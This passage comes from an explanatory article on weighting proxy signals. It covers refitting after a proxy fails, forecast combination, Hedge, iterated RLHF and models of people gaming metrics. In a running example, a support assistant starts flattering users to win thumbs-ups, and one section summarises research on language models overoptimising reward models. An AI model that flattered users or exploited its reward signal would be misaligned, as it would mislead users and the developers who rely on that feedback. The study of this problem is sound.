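| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Before any optimisation, the average true reward is 0.3085.

With proxy A, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.680 at n = 8, because it mostly selects output c. At n = 4,096 it nearly always selects output e, and the true reward drops to 0.100, well below the starting level.

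Wahi also models training as a flexible shift of probability towards higher-scoring outputs. With proxy A, this method peaks at 0.666 and ends at 0.398. A third method, which represents rewriting a prompt, can shift the outputs only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.603 because it can't put all the probability on output e.

The restricted method gives no such protection with proxy B. It ends at 0.042 because output a was already common, so a small shift is enough to make output a dominate. Best-of-n ends at zero, and the flexible method also ends below the starting level.

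The final figures depend on how far Wahi let each method run, and the experiment used no language model, so they don't support a general ranking of the methods. They do show that KL divergence alone is a poor guide to safety, since a small move towards a common error can do more damage than a large move elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

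The table sets out what weights can do about each kind of effect, with heavy-tailed error in a row of its own.

| Kind | Fitted weights | Hand-set weights | What else the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Give noisier proxies less weight and, under joint normality, make scores match expected outcomes | Often choose nearly as well, but scores can overpromise | Calibration for hand-set scores; less noisy proxies |
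| Heavy-tailed error | May shrink the proxy's weight, but extreme errors still dominate the top scores | Have the same problem at any weight above zero | Caps on the proxy where safe; limits on selection |
| Extremal | Match the average slope in the labelled range | Have the same problem if constant, though people may foresee the danger | Curves or limits; labels from the range that optimisation reaches |
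| Causal | Reward mere correlates if fitted to ordinary data; can find the right weight from experiments | Can be right if someone understands the cause | Experiments on the changes the firm intends to make |
| Adversarial | Reflect behaviour from before people responded | Can allow for gaming that someone foresees | Labels from after the response; proxies that are hard to fake |

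## When does refitting correctly lower a failing signal's weight?

Refitting correctly lowers a failing proxy's weight when the analyst has enough trustworthy outcome labels from after the failure. Without them, the weight can stay too high for months or years. Refitting can also lower the weight of a proxy that has not gotten worse.

Suppose thumbs-ups (B) at the support firm stop tracking solved problems, perhaps because the assistant has begun to flatter users. B's correlation with the target outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Everything else stays the same, so the expert check (A) still correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and at 0.3 with B. Four composites then track the outcome this well:

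| Composite | Weight on A | Weight on B | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Fitted before the change | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refitted after the change | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Refitting raises the correlation from 0.46 to 0.62. Most of that gain comes from removing B's large positive weight, since A alone reaches 0.60. The old fitted weights perform slightly better than equal weights, but only because they happened to put less weight on B.

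The last row of the table assumes ideal data. A real refit comes close to it only under these conditions:

- The outcome labels come from after the change.
- There are enough of them.
- They don't share the proxy's flaw.
- The proxy still varies among the labelled cases.
- The new relation lasts longer than it takes to collect labels and refit.

### Why the new weight is negative

The least-squares equations give B a weight of (0.05 − 0.3 × 0.6)/0.91, or −0.14, even though B still has a slightly positive correlation with solved problems. Thumbs-ups correlate with expert marks (0.3), which correlate with solved problems (0.6), and this connection alone would give B a correlation of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with the outcome. The actual correlation is only 0.05, so among conversations with the same expert mark, those with a thumbs-up turn out slightly worse. B's weight is zero when its correlation with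 the outcome is 0.18 and negative when it is lower.

The negative weight is correct and slightly useful for prediction, but in training it rewards the assistant for losing thumbs-ups. If the assistant became so curt that the share of users giving a thumbs-up fell from 50% to 10%, the composite would rise as much as if the expert's marks had gone up by 0.9 points, even though the assistant solved no more problems.

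A negative weight can be right for training if experiments show that changes that raise the proxy also lower the outcome, as with clickbait. Without such evidence, the firm can set B's weight to zero, which reduces the correlation by only 0.015.

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for forecasts. The best weight on the less accurate of two forecasts turns negative when the correlation between their errors exceeds the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger one. When the errors are highly correlated, estimates of the best weight are very unstable, so keeping the weights between 0 and 1 adds a little bias but removes a lot of random variation.

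### Old labels delay the fall

Refitting on labels from before the change returns the old weights, however many labels the firm has. In practice, the firm would probably refit on a rolling window, such as the last 12 months of phone calls, which contains both old and new labels for a year after the change:

| Share of window from after the change | Weight on B | Correlation with the outcome now |
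|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 75% | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| 100% | −0.14 | 0.62 |

B's weight reaches zero only when 71% of the window comes from after the change, which takes about eight and a half months. The firm also waits a month before it phones each customer, so the total delay is nine and a half months. If the target outcome were whether customers stay for two years, the first label for a customer from after the change would take two years to arrive, and B would keep a positive weight for about 32 months.

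A shorter window would respond faster, but the weights would be noisier. If the firm makes 25 calls a month and refits on one month of data at a time, B's weight has a standard error of 0.15 even when nothing has changed. The fitted weight would come out below 0.1 about one month in 20, although the right value is 0.35.

Another option is to discount old labels gradually instead of dropping them at a cutoff. Suppose each month's labels count 0.846 times as much as those of the following month. The resulting weights are about as noisy as those from a 12-month window, but after three months the new labels make up 39% of the total instead of 25%. B's weight is then 0.16 instead of 0.23. However, old labels never disappear completely, and they still make up 13% of the total after a year.

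Economists have used both methods since 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001), a reprint of their paper, derives the weights from each forecast's past errors. According to *Forecast combinations*, they proposed five procedures. The simplest procedure weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its squared errors over a recent window. Others discount older errors, move the weights only part of the way to their new values, or account for correlations between the errors.

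For example, suppose two forecasts have average squared errors of 4 and 5. The simplest procedure gives them weights of 0.56 and 0.44. If the less accurate forecast's average squared error jumps to 20, its weight falls to 0.31 once three of the 12 quarters in the window come after the jump, and to 0.17 once all of them do. This procedure can't produce a negative weight, because it ignores correlations between the errors.

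Diebold and Pauly (1987), in *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, extended the idea to regression. They fitted weights by least squares with more emphasis on recent data, and let the weights follow a curve over time or vary randomly. In their numerical examples, this could greatly reduce forecast errors. But they built changes into those examples, so the results don't show how often real forecasts would benefit. *Forecast combinations* reports that such adaptive weights are noisier and do quite poorly when the relation between the forecasts is stable.

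The best window length therefore depends on how often the relation changes, which the firm doesn't know. Clemen and Winkler (1986) explain that more data gives better and more stable weights if forecast errors keep the same pattern, but that a shorter window may be better if the pattern changes. The best length also depends on the method. In a simulation with sudden changes, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) found that windows of 20 or 40 observations made Bates and Granger's weights more accurate than a simple average, but made regression weights worse. Regression has more to estimate, so losing data reduces its accuracy more. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (2020) argues that fixed windows and preset curves may be too restrictive, and looks for weights that can follow a change of unknown form.

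### How many new labels does it take?

The smaller the fall in B's correlation, the more labels the firm needs to detect it. Suppose the firm knows that the old correlation was exactly 0.5, and tests whether the new one is different at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 35 new labels for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.05, and about 500 for the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.4. At 25 calls a month, 35 labels take about six weeks to collect and 500 take 20 months, plus the month's wait before each call.

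In reality the old correlation is also an estimate. If it came from 300 calls, the firm needs about 38 new labels to detect the fall to 0.05. Even with unlimited new labels, it would have only a 58% chance of detecting the fall to 0.4, because the old estimate would still be uncertain.

Failing to detect the smaller fall in B's correlation does little harm to prediction. With B's correlation at 0.4, the old weights give a composite correlation of 0.636, and perfectly refitted weights would give 0.643. The missed fall could matter more in training, where B's weight determines how strongly the composite rewards flattery.

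It is also easier to notice that B has failed than to estimate its new weight. With 35 new labels, the refitted weight of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.14, so the firm can't tell whether the right weight is slightly positive, zero or negative. It would need about 130 labels to distinguish −0.14 from zero at two standard errors. With fewer than about 33 labels, dropping B should rank conversations at least as well as refitting. The firm could therefore set B's weight to zero as soon as it detects the failure and refit later.

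Kim and colleagues show that a weighted combination can do worse than the original forecast when early data is scarce. Their system combines a forecast that the user can't retrain with one or two methods for correcting its errors. It sets starting weights from past data, then adjusts them as outcomes arrive. In one test on exchange rates, only 120 past forecasts were available to fit one of the correction methods. That method did well on the next stretch of past data, so it received over 96% of the starting weight in four of five runs. The combination ended with 23.0% more squared error than the uncorrected forecast.

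The system drove the bad method's weight to zero within the first quarter of the test. But each forecast covered 192 time steps, so the system made 192 more forecasts with the wrong weights before any outcome was complete. In the run that Kim and colleagues traced, those forecasts caused most of the extra error.

### Labels that share the proxy's flaw

Suppose the firm replaces its phone calls with an emailed question about whether the problem was solved. Flattered users give a thumbs-up and later tend to answer yes. Say this makes thumbs-up users' answers too favourable by one standard deviation of the true outcome. Least squares adds this error directly to B's weight. The error is 0.5 in standardised terms, so the refitted weight is −0.14 + 0.5 = 0.36, almost the same as before B failed.

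The composite's correlation with the emailed answers would be 0.72, up from 0.69 when both proxies worked and the labels were accurate, but its correlation with problems actually solved would be only 0.49. Collecting more emailed answers would make the firm more confident in the wrong weight without correcting it.

Kim and colleagues measured a similar problem in forecasts of electricity use. European grid operators publish a forecast for the next day, then publish a provisional figure within an hour of actual use and a settled figure up to three months later, after checking the meters. In Italy the provisional and settled figures differed by 9.4% on average. A system trained on provisional figures had 10.1% lower squared error than the operator's forecast when the researchers compared both with provisional figures. Against settled figures, the same predictions had 6.2% more error than the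 operator's.

Changing the weights could not have fixed this. If the settled figure is higher than the provisional one by d, every forecast of the provisional figure is too low by d, and so is any combination of those forecasts whose weights add up to 1. This explanation is only approximate, because the real difference was closer to a changing percentage than to a constant.

When the system learned from settled figures instead, its error in Italy was 68.4% lower than the operator's with no extra delay and 50.2% lower with a 30-day delay. Late labels that measured the right outcome were therefore much better than quick labels that measured a slightly different one. Quick labels were good enough in Hungary, where the provisional and settled figures differed by only 0.6%. Measured against the settled figures, the system cut the error there by 53.2% with provisional labels and by 46.9% with settled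 labels that arrived 30 days late.

### A working proxy can look as if it has failed

Now suppose thumbs-ups still track solved problems as well as before, but the firm has the assistant write several drafts and send the one most likely to get a thumbs-up. Nearly 98% of conversations now get one, so B's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.15, or 30% of what it was. On average, conversations with a thumbs-up still have better outcomes than those without, by one standard deviation of the outcome as measured before the change.

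B's correlation with the outcome nevertheless falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the old correlation and u is the new spread divided by the old one, the new correlation is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The correlation falls because B now has the same value in almost every conversation, so it can explain little of the variation in outcomes. A manager who watches only correlations might conclude that B had failed. She can check the raw slope, which is the difference in outcome between conversations with and without a thumbs-up. The slope stays at 1 standard deviation under range restriction but falls to 0.1 if B has really stopped working, as in the flattery example.

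The least-squares weight also stays at 0.70 per thumbs-up in raw units, but in standardised units it falls from 0.35 to 0.12. The drafts' chances of a thumbs-up still vary as much as before, so if the firm uses 0.12 to choose between drafts, B will have only about a third of the influence it should have relative to A.

The estimate of the raw weight is right on average but imprecise. Among 300 labelled conversations, only about seven have no thumbs-up, so the estimate depends heavily on how those seven turned out. Its standard error is about 0.28, compared with 0.09 before selection began. The firm would need roughly ten times as many labels to restore the old precision. It could instead send a randomly chosen draft in a small share of conversations and phone all of those customers.

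Repeated testing can also make a working proxy look broken. If the firm tests each month's calls separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. B's weight can also fall because another proxy changes, as it does when the firm adds a duplicate rating. If the expert check's correlation with the outcome rose to 0.8, B's weight would drop from 0.35 to 0.29.

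### When the relation changes too fast

Refitting can do worse than leaving the weights alone if a signal's relation to the outcome changes again before the new weights come into use. Suppose B's correlation with the outcome alternates each quarter between 0.5 and 0.05, perhaps because the firm's busy and quiet seasons bring different customers. The firm refits every quarter on the previous quarter's labels, so it always uses weights fitted to the other season. The composite's correlation with the outcome then averages 0.48, compared with 0.54 for fixed equal weights and 0.61 for weights fitted to a full year.

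Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a correction method that updated quickly. By the time a forecast's outcome was known, the method had changed so much that its past errors were a poor guide to its current ones. On one dataset, the combination did worse than all of its component forecasts. Making the method learn ten times more slowly removed the harm. Because they chose the slower rate after seeing the test results, this supports their explanation but doesn't establish a safe rate.

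The support firm would have the same problem if it updated its assistant every week. Its phone calls would be about a version roughly four updates old. If the latest update had introduced flattery, the refitted weights wouldn't reflect it for at least a month, and the firm would train several more versions with those weights in the meantime.

### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights offer a way to change weights after every outcome instead of refitting at intervals. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, show that researchers in many fields have used the same basic rule. In the version called Hedge, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, each source of predictions is an "expert". After each outcome, the algorithm measures each expert's loss (how wrong it was) and sets

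new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The learning rate, η, controls how strongly a bad prediction counts against an expert.

Hedge comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single best expert in hindsight. With K experts, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the limit as

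regret ≤ √(T/2 × ln K)

if the user sets η to √(8 ln K / T). For 20 experts, the limit is about 39 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.039 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.012 per round, if the user has set η for that length. The average loss therefore approaches that of the best expert, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains, and the user doesn't need to assume that the future will resemble the past.

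But the guarantee compares Hedge with the best single expert, not with the best combination of experts. Suppose the support firm uses two experts, one predicting the outcome from A alone and the other from B alone. While both proxies work, their average squared errors are 0.64 and 0.75. With η at 0.1 and equal starting weights, Hedge would cut the weight on B's predictions to 10% after about 200 labels. B would still be useful, since the best composite gives A a weight of 0.49 and B a weight of 0.35. To avoid this, the firm could include some composites among the experts.

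If B fails at the start, its predictions have an average squared error of 1.20, and Hedge cuts B's weight to 10% after about 40 labels. So a low weight under Hedge might mean that a proxy has failed, or only that another proxy is better.

A failing expert can also keep a high weight for a long time because of its earlier record. Suppose one expert does better than another by 0.1 per label for 1,000 labels, then starts doing worse by 0.5 per label. Its accumulated lead is 100, so it keeps the larger weight for another 200 labels. A higher learning rate doesn't shorten this period, because the weights depend on total losses since the start and become equal only when the totals do.

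The guarantee can still hold, because it compares Hedge with a single expert over the whole period. If one expert has an average loss of 0.2 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, and another has the reverse, each has an average loss of 0.4 overall. Switching experts at the midpoint would give an average loss of 0.2, but Hedge guarantees only that the average will approach 0.4.

*Online Learning for Non-Stationary A/B Tests* (2018) describes algorithms that aim for low "shifting regret", which measures their performance against a sequence of experts rather than a single expert. One of them, Fixed-Share, redistributes a little weight after each round. According to *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011), this keeps every expert's weight above a set minimum. If the minimum is 1% and η is 0.5, an expert at the minimum that starts doing better by 0.5 per label can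 catch up in about 18 labels. The drawback is that bad experts always keep some weight. In Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, redistributing 1% each round gave average results 1.41 percentage points worse than Hedge.

Late outcomes weaken the guarantee too. Kim and colleagues note that under a fixed delay the limit on regret still grows with √T, but is larger by a factor of about the square root of the delay. The guarantee also applies only to the outcome the algorithm receives. If the firm gives Hedge the emailed answers, Hedge will do nearly as well as the best expert at predicting those answers.

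Hedge can still work well in practice. Kim and colleagues used it to combine an original forecast with two correction methods on seven benchmark datasets, with four different forecasting models. Across the 28 pairs of dataset and model, squared error fell by up to 11.5% and never rose by more than 0.15%. In the electricity study, the system, judged on provisional figures, reduced the average error in all seven zones, by between 0.09% (Belgium) and 57.3% (Hungary). In Denmark, where the operator's forecast was already very accurate, one correction method alone raised the error by 85%, but the combination lowered it by 0.5%.

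On the benchmarks, a correction fitted once and never updated reduced the error in all 28 pairs. The combination reduced it in 25 and raised it slightly in the other three, but its average improvement was larger, at 4.0% compared with 2.2%.

### Retraining reward models on fresh labels

Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is similar to refitting. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Each round of iterated RLHF repeats this with a new reward model, trained on people's choices between the latest language model's answers.

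Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter language model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human labellers; theirs had 7 billion parameters. In each round, they trained a much smaller reward model on the large model's choices between pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.

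The gap between the small model's scores and the true scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from the original (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point if each round restarted from the original language model. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

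This process replaces the whole reward model rather than changing the weights on a fixed set of proxies. A new reward model can learn to recognise a kind of answer that the old one misjudged. If none of the support firm's proxies detects flattery, refitting can only lower the weight on all thumbs-ups, including those for good answers.

Training on the labels from all rounds worked best. The simulated labeller's preferences never changed, so the old labels were still correct, but the language model had started giving new kinds of answers, and the reward model also needed labels for those. The case for discounting old data still holds in the flattery example, where the old labels describe a relation between thumbs-ups and solved problems that no longer exists, so keeping them does harm.

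Much of the advantage of using all the labels may have come from having more of them. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the latest round's data, it did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Because the same simulated labeller both trained and judged the models, the experiment can't show what happens when human labellers reward flattery.

Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the latest language model instead of restarting from the original. That model overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though it was training on newer reward models. A developer who corrects a reward may therefore also have to go back to a version of the model that had not yet learned to exploit the old reward.

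## What happens to fitted weights when people game the signals?

When people game a proxy, its weight affects how much they game it. Refitting therefore estimates a relationship that will change again once the firm uses the new weight. In the standard model of this problem, refitting moves the weight in the right direction but leaves it too high. If gaming is strong enough in that model, the weight swings up and down without settling.

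### A model of gaming

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a designer who uses a measurement to decide how much each person gets, when everyone wants more. Suppose the support firm pays contractors to handle conversations and wants each contractor's bonus to match the quality of their work. The firm can see only how often customers give each contractor a thumbs-up.

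Contractors differ in two ways. The first is what Frankel and Kartik call the natural action, η, which here is the thumbs-up rate a contractor would get without begging. The model assumes that this is exactly the quality the firm wants to reward. The second is gaming ability, γ, which covers both skill at begging and willingness to do it. The firm uses a linear rule:

bonus = β × thumbs-ups + constant

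Begging takes effort, and the cost of that effort rises with the square of the extra thumbs-ups. Each contractor begs until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives

thumbs-ups = η + mβγ

The manipulability m is how far people in general can move the measure. Gaming grows in proportion to β, so a contractor whose bonus ignores thumbs-ups (β = 0) doesn't beg for them.

From here on, each quantity is a deviation from its average, and η and γ are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose m is also 1. One contractor is 1 above average in quality and average at begging. A second is average in quality and 1 above average at begging. With a weight of 1, both have thumbs-ups 1 above average, so they get the same bonus. With a weight of 0.5, the second contractor begs half as much and each thumbs-up pays half as much, so her bonus falls from 1 to 0.25. The first contractor's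 bonus falls only to 0.5.

The firm's loss is the average squared gap between bonus and quality:

loss = (1 − β)² + m²β⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality. The second is the loss from rewarding begging, and it rises steeply with the weight because a higher weight both encourages begging and rewards it more.

### Three ways to choose the weight

Before paying any bonus, the firm audits some contractors to measure their quality and regresses quality on thumbs-ups. Nobody is begging yet, so the regression gives a weight of 1. Frankel and Kartik call this the naive weight.

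Once the firm pays bonuses at this weight, contractors start begging. The firm audits them again and refits. With these variances, a regression on data from a period with weight β gives a new weight of 1/(1 + m²β²). For m = 1, the refits go like this:

| Round | Weight | Loss expected from the audits | Loss after contractors respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
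| 4 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The weight overshoots each time because every regression assumes contractors will keep begging as much as they did in the last round. Contractors beg less after round 2, so thumbs-ups look reliable and the weight goes back up, which leads contractors to beg more again. The swings shrink, and the weight settles at about 0.68, the fixed point at which a regression on data produced under that weight gives the same weight.

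A third firm predicts how contractors will respond to each possible weight, chooses the weight with the lowest resulting loss, and commits to keeping it. The table compares the options.

| Method | Weight | Loss | Weight from a new regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore thumbs-ups | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refit until it settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Commit | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

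The naive weight does no better than giving everyone the same bonus. Once refitting settles, it achieves 96% of the improvement the best weight would bring, so its main problem in this example is the losses before it settles.

The committed weight is below the fixed point for a general reason. The fixed-point weight is the best response to the current data, so lowering it slightly would do almost no harm if behaviour stayed the same. But a lower weight also leads contractors to beg less, which makes thumbs-ups more informative. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.63, for example, reduces the loss from bad information by 0.032 and increases the loss from underusing that information by only 0.009.

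The committed weight is hard to keep to. When the firm uses 0.59, a new regression gives a weight of 0.74, and judging by the audits, switching to it would cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. But contractors would respond by begging more, and the loss would rise to 0.370. A firm that refits automatically will therefore replace the best weight, because the data make it look too low.

Some designers can't commit to underusing the data, even if they understand why it would help. Frankel and Kartik point out that if many banks use the same credit data, a bank that deliberately underuses it puts itself at a disadvantage. It also does little to reduce gaming, since borrowers respond to the whole market. In that case the fixed point is a prediction of where competition will lead, and improving on it would take regulation or collusion.

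### When refitting never settles

With these variances and no correlation, refitting settles only if m is below 2. Near the fixed point, each refit multiplies the error in the current weight by the slope of 1/(1 + m²β²). At the fixed point, m²β³ = 1 − β, so the slope, −2m²β³, equals −2(1 − β). Errors therefore shrink if the fixed point is above 0.5 and grow if it is below. The fixed point is 0.5 when m²/8 = 0.5, or m = 2, and it is higher for smaller m.

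Above that level, the weight eventually alternates between two values whose sum is 1 and whose product is 1/m². With m = 3, they are 0.87 and 0.13. The loss is 5.2 in the high-weight rounds and 0.76 in the low-weight ones, compared with 1 for ignoring thumbs-ups and 0.56 for the committed weight of 0.33.

Moving the weight only halfway towards each new regression result would stop the alternation. With m = 3, the weight would go from 1 to 0.55 to 0.41 and then settle at the fixed point of about 0.40, which is still higher than the best weight.

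### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that people differ in gaming ability. Gaming does damage here because the firm can't tell whether a contractor earned more thumbs-ups through better work or more effective begging. If every contractor begged equally well, all their thumbs-ups would rise by the same amount. The firm could subtract that amount through the constant, and the naive weight of 1 would match every bonus to quality.

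The model also assumes that gaming is useless. If contractors raised their thumbs-ups by learning to solve more problems, the firm might want a higher weight to encourage that learning. Frankel and Kartik show that the result can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also prepare well for courses. With m = 1, the best weight is above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the designer wants to reward.

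A designer who cares about the effort people waste on gaming should set the weight even lower. But if better contractors are less willing to beg, the best weight can exceed the naive one. With a correlation of −0.5 and m = 0.2, mild begging mostly narrows the visible gap between good and bad contractors, and a weight slightly above 1 restores it.

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, which they acknowledge is restrictive. Among those rules, they find that when quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is between 79% and 100% of the fixed point, however strong the gaming. In that case, a firm whose refits have settled never needs to cut the weight by more than about a fifth.

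### Several metrics at once

When a score combines several metrics, gaming can be a reason to raise some of the weights. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, models a credit bureau that combines several features of a borrower into a score, which a bank uses to make a decision. He compares three cases: the bank sees all the features and responds as it likes; the bureau commits to a scoring formula but the bank interprets the score as it likes; and the bank commits to its decisions in advance.

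In his two-feature example, each feature equals the borrower's quality plus independent noise of the same size, plus gaming. Gaming ability varies between borrowers on both features, but its standard deviation on feature 2 can be up to twice that on feature 1. At twice the spread, the best linear weights work out as follows:

| Case | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Average squared error |
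|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (gaming ignored) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Bank sees the features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Bureau commits to a score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Bank commits to its decisions | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

To discourage gaming, the bureau lowers the weight on feature 2 and raises the weight on feature 1, so that the score is right on average. If it lowered both weights, the bank would realise that the score understated differences between borrowers and would respond to it more strongly, restoring the incentive to game. A bank that could see the features would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289, but this bank sees only the score and can't separate the features.

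When the bank itself can commit, this constraint disappears and both weights fall. Ball proves that, when the features' errors are uncorrelated, every weight is lower under full commitment than in the bureau's score. In this example, though, the gains from commitment are tiny, and moving from the naive weights to the settled ones gives nearly all the improvement.

Differences in how much people game a signal matter more here than the overall amount of gaming. If all borrowers could inflate feature 2 by the same large amount, the bank would subtract that amount and lose no information. A manager who lowers a weight because "everyone games that metric" may therefore be mistakenly correcting for the amount of gaming instead of its variation.

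### A field experiment in Kenya

To choose a weight and commit to it, a designer has to know how people will respond to weights nobody has used yet. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured people's responses by paying them to game the signals.

They worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi and 1,557 participants, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated the digital lenders then common in Kenya, which use data such as calls and texts to decide how much to lend. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a single day, a loss that refitting afterwards could not have prevented.

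In the first phase, the researchers randomly assigned participants to simple rules that each paid for one behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving more texts. The changes in behaviour showed how costly each one was to game:

- People found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones.
- Texts, which are cheap, were easier to change than calls.
- Simple measures, such as average talk time, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much talk time varied.
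- Gaming ability differed substantially between people. Those who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier, but most of the differences had no visible explanation.

Björkegren and colleagues then fitted "strategy-robust" weights, which minimise the error on the data as they would be after everyone had responded to those weights. Ordinary least squares minimises the error on the data as they are. If nobody can game the signals, the two methods give the same weights.

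In the second phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule. Revealing the rule reduced the accuracy of ordinary rules by 17% on average and of robust rules by 6%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported losses of 23% and 8%. The exact sizes therefore depend on the analysis, but in both versions the robust rules lost about a third as much accuracy as the ordinary ones.

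This is direct evidence that weights can account for gaming before it happens. It is a limited guide to other settings because the participants were playing for small rewards, and the researchers had to assume that a person who is good at gaming one behaviour is equally good, in relative terms, at gaming the others. The measured difficulty of gaming each behaviour could also change as people learn new tricks or share them.

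The evidence on repeated refitting comes from a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly refitting can go. Of its three metrics, the first predicts the outcome best but is also the easiest to game, and people who naturally score high on it are ten times as good at gaming as everyone else.

| Method | Weight on metric 1 | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on ungamed data | 3.04 | 3,961 |
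| One refit | 0.06 | 626 |
| Two refits, latest round only | 3.11 | 4,332 |
| 1,000 refits, latest round only | 3.74 | 11,612 |
| 1,001 refits, latest round only | 0.70 | 565 |
| 1,000 refits, all past rounds | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.50 | 1.94 |

Refitting on the latest round alone does far worse than ignoring the metrics and giving everyone the average decision, which would have an error of about 10. The weights also never settle. Some of the weights that do this badly have an error of only 0.27 on the data used to fit them, the same as least squares on ungamed data. Refitting on all past rounds dampens the swings and brings the error down to 4.4 after three refits, but it takes about a thousand refits to get close to the robust result.

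The advice to drop old labels when a relation has changed suits a proxy that has permanently stopped working. But when people are responding to the weights, a firm that drops labels from earlier rounds loses its only record of how behaviour changes with the weight.

The robust method needs reasonably accurate estimates of gaming costs. When Björkegren and colleagues doubled the costs and ignored the links between metrics, the error rose from 1.94 to 10.8, slightly worse than giving everyone the average decision. Two refits on the accumulated data brought the error down to 2.5. Starting with a rough model of gaming and then refitting therefore avoided the worst early rounds and quickly got close to the best result.

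Shrinking all the weights in the usual way to avoid fitting noise is no substitute for accounting for gaming. In another simulation, LASSO, a method that pushes small weights to zero, dropped the harder-to-game metric first because it was the weaker predictor in the ungamed data.

### When everyone games equally

Frankel and Kartik's result seems to conflict with that of Milli and colleagues, who find that the best weights for users do not depend on how easily producers can inflate a behaviour. The results differ because the two producers in Milli and colleagues' model have the same gaming costs.

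Milli and colleagues describe each behaviour, such as a click or a like, by three properties:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better of two items.
- Noise is the variance of the platform's prediction that the user will do it.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for producers to inflate it.

If the prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weights for the user are proportional to

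value-faithfulness / noise

For example, suppose the user is 30 percentage points more likely to like the better item but only 10 points more likely to click on it. Likes are rare and harder to predict, with a variance of 0.04 compared with 0.01 for clicks. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 7.5 for likes and 10 for clicks, so likes get 43% of the weight and clicks get 57%, although likes are three times as value-faithful. With these weights, the better item comes first 90% of the time. Weights based on value-faithfulness alone would give likes 75% of the weight and put the better item first 88% of the time.

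When one of the two producers responds by inflating clicks, its chance of ranking first rises and the other's falls by the same amount. Each therefore gains as much as the other from inflating a little more, and the effort is the same, so they inflate equally and the ranking doesn't change.

The effort still leaves the producers worse off. Suppose inflating likes takes four times as much effort as inflating clicks, with cost parameters of 20 and 5 in the model. Each producer then raises its click rate by 14 percentage points and its like rate by about 3, and the effort is as bad for it as losing 5.5 percentage points of its chance of coming first. Neither gains anything, but a producer that stopped would fall behind.

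This equality depends on both producers being equally good at writing clickbait. If the producer of the worse item were better at it, the two efforts would no longer cancel out, and users would benefit from a lower weight on clicks. Real platforms have both amateurs and professional marketers, so Frankel and Kartik's assumption of unequal gaming ability seems more realistic for most of them.

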